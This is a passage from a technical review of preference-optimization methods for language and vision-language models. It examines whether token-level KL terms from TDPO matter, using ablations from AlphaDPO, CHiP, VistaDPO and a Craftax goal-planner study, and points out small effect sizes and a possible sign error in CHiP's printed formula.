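AlphaDPO may still be a good method, since its loss does not depend on the lemma, but that loss works differently from TDPO's. The stop-gradient covers the whole target, so M* changes only the weight of each pair and does not pull the policy towards the reference model. A pair that the policy already separates well gets a higher target, and so more weight than it would under SimPO. With α = 0.2, a pair one standard deviation above average, whose score difference equals γ, has a weight of 0.55 instead of 0.50.

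### TDPO's correction inside AlphaDPO

Wu and colleagues also tried replacing M with δ in their own loss, which is a more useful comparison than the lemma. The table below shows AlpacaEval 2 win rates for Llama3-8B-Instruct. It includes other methods from their setting with ArmoRM labels because the TDPO comparison matches that setting.

| Method | Length-controlled | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.9% | 50.8% |
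| TDPO | 52.8% | 45.9% |
| SimPO | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| AlphaDPO with TDPO's δ | 56.9% | 50.4% |
| AlphaDPO with M | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| AlphaDPO with M, no length normalization | 51.1% | 54.0% |

AlphaDPO beats TDPO by 5.9 points on the length-controlled measure. SimPO, which has neither a KL term nor an adjustable target, beats TDPO by 2.8 points on the same measure. Without length normalization, AlphaDPO falls below TDPO on the length-controlled measure but stays well ahead on the ordinary one. Wu and colleagues list the settings they searched for the other baselines but none for TDPO, so TDPO may also have been less well tuned.

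They attribute the 1.8-point difference between δ and M to errors in token-level calculations when the reference model is poor. But both use the same reference model, and SeqKL is calculated exactly for the given contexts, whereas a log-ratio is a noisy estimate. The difference is also about one standard error. Two DPO results they report for this setting differ by 0.8 points with length control and 2.5 without, so a 1.8-point difference needs no special explanation.

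Another ablation suggests that divergence from the reference model contributes little to AlphaDPO's gain. When the adjustable target depended only on the policy's probabilities, the length-controlled win rate was 57.2%, slightly above the result with δ. Omitting the standardization of M gave 56.5%, and setting γ to zero gave 51.2%. Without the stop-gradient, the win rate fell to 2.7%, probably because the adjustable target then cancelled or reversed the preference signal.

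Wu and colleagues report that increasing α left the KL on chosen and rejected responses level with or slightly lower than under SimPO. The policy's divergence can therefore be limited somewhat without a KL gradient, at least compared with SimPO, which has no reference model.

### Whether every position needs a KL

The three methods remove different parts of TDPO's calculation, and each adds changes that could explain its results.

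| | SparsePO | FPO | AlphaDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared between the models | Next-token distributions where the mask is not zero | Pooled features | Probabilities of the two responses |
| Sum over the vocabulary for the penalty | Yes | No | No |
| Pull towards the reference model | Uncertain, because of the sign | On rejected responses | None |
| Other changes from TDPO | Masked log-ratios; different β or learning rate in some tests | Length normalization | Length normalization, target γ, standardized M |

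These experiments give no reason to think that a dense KL term is necessary. FPO matches TDPO2 without the vocabulary sum, random masks do nearly as well as learned ones, and AlphaDPO gets higher scores with no KL gradient. However, the findings do not show that the substitutes reproduce the KL term's effect, because SimPO, which has neither a KL term nor a substitute for one, performs about as well as FPO and better than TDPO in Wu and colleagues' setting. A simpler explanation is that the KL term contributed little to these benchmark scores.

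SparsePO's gains, if real, may come from masking the log-ratios. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses an earlier DPO model to find the most informative 30% of tokens and trains only on those. It reports better results than competing methods and up to 60% less processor time, without a full-vocabulary KL. Separating the effect of masking the log-ratios from that of masking the KL would require SparsePO runs that mask only the KL and leave every log-ratio in place.

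Length normalization is the largest known confound in the other two methods. In Wu and colleagues' setting, removing length normalization changes AlphaDPO's length-controlled win rate by 7.6 points, four times the effect of replacing M with δ. A clean test would add length normalization to TDPO2 as well, then apply TDPO2's KL term to all positions, a random third of them, or none. It would compare reward and diversity at the same divergence from the reference model.

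## Removing the KL term from a vision-language training objective

The most direct way to find out what a KL term contributes is to train the same model with and without it, changing nothing else. Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025), in *CHiP*, ran this test on a vision-language model, which receives an image with the prompt and answers in text. Such models often hallucinate, describing things that are not in the image. CHiP is a training method for reducing hallucination, and its loss includes a SeqKL term taken from TDPO.

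### Four losses in one objective

CHiP minimizes the sum

L_response + L_image + λ · L_segment + γ · L_KL.

The response loss is ordinary DPO with the image as part of the prompt. The segment loss is DPO with length normalization and extra weight on the phrases in which the two responses differ. The image loss raises the log-ratio of the chosen response given the original image above its log-ratio given a noisy copy. The fourth term is

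L_KL = sg( β · SeqKL(x, y_w; π_ref || π_θ) ) − β · SeqKL(x, y_l; π_ref || π_θ),

where x again includes the image. TDPO2 has this difference inside the sigmoid, as part of the margin, but CHiP adds it to the loss separately.

Fu and colleagues set β to 0.5 and γ to 0.1, and they attribute the value of γ to Zeng and colleagues. But Zeng and colleagues set β to 0.1 and use a default weight of 0.5 for the SeqKL difference, so Fu and colleagues may have confused the two coefficients.

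The main ablation uses LLaVA-1.6 7B, an open model, trained on about 5,000 pairs. In each pair, the rejected response is a description with hallucinations and the chosen response is a corrected version. Training took only about 470 updates, with batches of 32 pairs and three passes through the data.

### The ablation

Object HalBench uses 300 test cases to check whether a model's descriptions mention objects that are not in the image. MMHal-Bench uses GPT-4 to judge a model's answers to 96 questions about images.

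| Training loss | Object HalBench: responses with a hallucination | Object HalBench: hallucinated object mentions | MMHal-Bench: hallucination rate | MMHal-Bench: quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 11.03% | 6.61% | 43.75% | 2.73 |
| CHiP | 4.92% | 3.21% | 39.63% | 2.89 |
| CHiP without SeqKL | 6.08% | 3.77% | 40.75% | 2.71 |
| CHiP without the segment loss | 8.55% | 5.16% | 40.63% | 2.69 |
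| CHiP without the image loss | 9.19% | 5.77% | 42.40% | 2.70 |
| CHiP without the segment loss or SeqKL | 9.76% | 5.47% | 41.71% | 2.78 |

Removing the SeqKL term raises the share of Object HalBench responses that contain a hallucination by 1.16 points, compared with 3.63 points for removing the segment loss and 4.27 for removing the image loss. On MMHal-Bench, removing the SeqKL term has about the same effect as removing the segment loss.

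CHiP lowers the Object HalBench score by 6.11 points relative to DPO, but it adds three losses at once, and the whole gain might have come from the image loss. The ablation isolates the effect of the SeqKL term when the other three losses are present. That effect is not a fixed share of the total gain. The three removals raise the score by a combined 9.06 points, more than CHiP gained over DPO, so the losses evidently work better together than separately.

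The last row of the table allows a second test of the SeqKL term, this time without the segment loss. Adding the term lowers the Object HalBench rate from 9.76% to 8.55%, almost the same change as before. It also lowers the MMHal-Bench hallucination rate by about a percentage point, but the quality score falls from 2.78 to 2.69.

All of these effects are small for tests of this size. On Object HalBench, a difference of 1.16 points amounts to three or four responses, and each rate near 5% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. On MMHal-Bench, one question is worth 1.04 points, so the term's effect is about one answer. A more detailed table in the same paper also gives CHiP a quality score of 2.84 instead of 2.89. Using the lower score would remove more than a quarter of the apparent gain from the SeqKL term.

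Fu and colleagues report no repeated training runs, and they ran the ablation on only one of their two models. They also chose λ = 3 for LLaVA with the SeqKL term in place. Without the term, a different λ might have worked better, so the ablation could overstate what the term adds. They did not report a search over γ, so it is unclear whether a larger weight would help or hurt.

### The printed sign

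As printed, CHiP's SeqKL term works against TDPO2's purpose. TDPO2 adds the chosen response's SeqKL minus the rejected response's to the margin, which training increases. CHiP puts the same expression in the loss, which training decreases, without reversing the sign.

In TDPO2, the chosen response's SeqKL still affects the weight of the pair, but when the term is outside the sigmoid, the stop-gradient keeps that SeqKL from affecting training. Only the rejected response's SeqKL can then influence training, and the loss falls as it rises. Suppose the chosen response has a SeqKL of 5 and the rejected one has 12. With CHiP's coefficients, the term adds −0.35 to the loss. If the rejected response's SeqKL grows to 20, the term adds −0.75.

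In the film-review example, the policy has moved from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.8, 0.15, 0.05). TDPO2's KL term on a rejected response pushes the logits back towards the reference, in the direction (−0.3, 0.15, 0.15). The printed CHiP term pushes them further away, in the direction (0.3, −0.15, −0.15).

Unlike TDPO2's KL gradient, this push has a constant coefficient, so it does not fade as training succeeds. The coefficient on the response loss's log-ratios starts five times as large but becomes the smaller of the two once the DPO margin passes 2.2. Forward KL has no upper limit, so the loss as printed has no lower limit. A run of 470 updates at a low learning rate may be too short for the push to cause visible damage.

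The sign matters more with these training pairs than it would elsewhere, because a description and its corrected version often begin with the same words. On that shared passage, TDPO2's KL term pulls the policy towards the reference. With the printed sign, the term pushes the policy away from the reference instead, and the response loss has no direct gradient there to oppose it.

The signs in the CHiP paper's appendix are inconsistent. One formula reverses TDPO's SeqKL difference, the full loss that follows has TDPO2's sign, and the final formula for CHiP's own term has the wrong sign again. Fu and colleagues probably took the expression out of the sigmoid and forgot the minus sign in front of the logarithm. The version published at ICLR has the same formula.

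The paper is consistent with either sign of the KL term, and only the training code, which the team says is public, could show which one produced the results. If the code uses TDPO2's sign, the ablation is weak evidence that a forward KL penalty on rejected responses reduces hallucination. If the code matches the printed formula, the same results are evidence against TDPO's reasoning, because the model did slightly better when pushed away from the reference model. That could happen because the reference model also tends to hallucinate.

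With either sign, the term is a penalty or a bonus on the rejected response alone, so the ablation provides no evidence about balancing divergence between the two responses.

### TDPO without the other losses

Fu and colleagues also trained LLaVA with what they call token-level preference optimization alone, labelled TDPO, and compared it with DPO. This run probably used the full loss from the appendix, which has TDPO2's sign. It cannot have used the SeqKL term by itself, because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, where the gradient of SeqKL is zero, so its weights would never have changed. If the run did use the full loss, it and the ablation may have tested the SeqKL term with opposite signs.

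| Measure | DPO | TDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench: responses with a hallucination | 11.03% | 9.56% |
| MMHal-Bench: hallucination rate | 43.75% | 42.71% |
| HallusionBench: correct answers | 56.60% | 57.22% |
| AMBER: responses with a hallucination | 38.9% | 37.6% |
| AMBER: hallucinated object mentions | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| AMBER: share of the image's objects mentioned | 61.0% | 61.3% |

TDPO matches or slightly beats DPO on every row. The gaps are again tiny: four or five responses on Object HalBench, one question on MMHal-Bench, and seven of 1,129 on HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions and false knowledge. On MMHal-Bench, TDPO only matches the rate of the untrained LLaVA, while DPO is one question worse.

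The SeqKL term lowers the Object HalBench rate by 1.2 to 1.5 points in all three comparisons, including the two in the ablation. This is stronger evidence than a single result, but a term with no effect would still lower the rate in all three about one time in eight.

Unlike TDPO alone, full CHiP lowers the share of objects mentioned on AMBER, from 61.0% for both the untrained model and DPO to 57.8%. Fu and colleagues found in the responses that CHiP tends to leave out objects that are ambiguous in the image. They rule out shorter answers as the explanation, since average length on AMBER drops only from 127 under DPO to 124. On Object HalBench it drops from 160 to 151, about 6%, which is far too little to explain a hallucination rate cut by more than half. A more cautious model is useful for some purposes, but part of CHiP's improvement comes from describing less of what is in the image.

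The ablation does not report coverage, so it is unclear which loss makes the model more cautious. TDPO's 61.3% suggests that a SeqKL term with TDPO2's sign is not enough to make the model more cautious. The paper repeats the claim that token-level training helps maintain diversity, citing Zeng and colleagues, but reports no measure of diversity or SeqKL.

### Video models

Later multimodal work has mostly kept a token-level KL. *VistaDPO* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with CHiP, trains models that answer questions about videos. It combines preference losses for the response, the whole video, short clips and individual objects with the same SeqKL term, again with a weight of 0.1 and the same printed sign. An appendix describes the term as making the policy diverge from the rejected sequence, so the sign may be intentional, at least in this paper.

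The ablation removes losses one after another. On VideoHallucer, a test of hallucination about videos, the full method scores 54.3 overall. The score falls to 52.8 without the object loss and to 49.4 without both the object loss and the SeqKL term, so the term appears to add 3.4 points when the object loss is absent. The ablation doesn't include a run that removes only the SeqKL term from the full objective.

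However, those scores are hard to trust. VideoHallucer pairs a basic question with a question about something false, and a pair counts towards the overall score only if both answers are right. Without the object loss, the model answers 98.1% of the basic questions and 62.0% of the others correctly, so at least 60.1% of pairs should be right, but the reported overall score is 52.8%. Removing the SeqKL term as well lowers each component score by only 0.5 points. Unless the team averaged the overall score differently, the 3.4-point difference in that score may be an error in the table.

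*Self-alignment of Large Video Language Models with Refined Regularized Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the KL term more conventionally. Its preference loss rewards only the phrases that contain the key differences between two answers, and a token-wise KL regularizer limits how far the policy can drift from the reference model to exploit this narrow reward.

### A planner for a game

The clearest multimodal test so far uses a very different task: setting goals for a separate agent in Craftax-Classic, a survival game with 22 achievements. *Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B for this task on pairs of plans. The chosen plan was recorded during play, and the rejected one suits the situation less well, often with a goal or priority changed.

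Their loss has the SeqKL difference inside the sigmoid, with the same sign as in TDPO1. They combine it with KLDPO, a version of DPO that gives more weight to pairs with a high loss. The KL in KLDPO limits how far the weights on the training pairs can depart from equal weighting, and is unrelated to the token-level KL. The team tested both ideas separately and together, so the effect of SeqKL can be seen with and without KLDPO. The table shows standard deviations alongside the agent's score, which combines its success rates on all the achievements.

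| Weighting of pairs | Without SeqKL | With SeqKL |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 31.9 ± 1.1 (DPO) | 32.6 ± 1.0 (TDPO) |
| More weight on high-loss pairs | 33.7 ± 1.0 (KLDPO) | 34.9 ± 0.7 (KLTDPO) |

SeqKL adds 0.7 points with equal weighting and 1.2 with unequal weighting. Switching from equal to unequal weighting adds 1.8 points without SeqKL and 2.3 with it. If each figure averages five runs, as the paper's learning curves do, the 0.7-point gain is about one standard error and the 1.2-point gain is about two. The two changes may reinforce each other, because SeqKL raises the loss on pairs whose rejected response has more divergence, and KLDPO then gives those pairs even more weight.

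Supervised fine-tuning alone scores 32.1, slightly above DPO and only half a point below TDPO. DPO had quickly learned to rank almost every training pair correctly, but this did not lead to useful goals. The score is also an indirect measure of the planner, since it depends on how well the agent learns to follow the goals. The five seeds appear to cover only the agent's training. If Qi and colleagues fine-tuned each planner only once, the standard deviations leave out the variation between fine-tuning runs, which matters most for comparing the losses.
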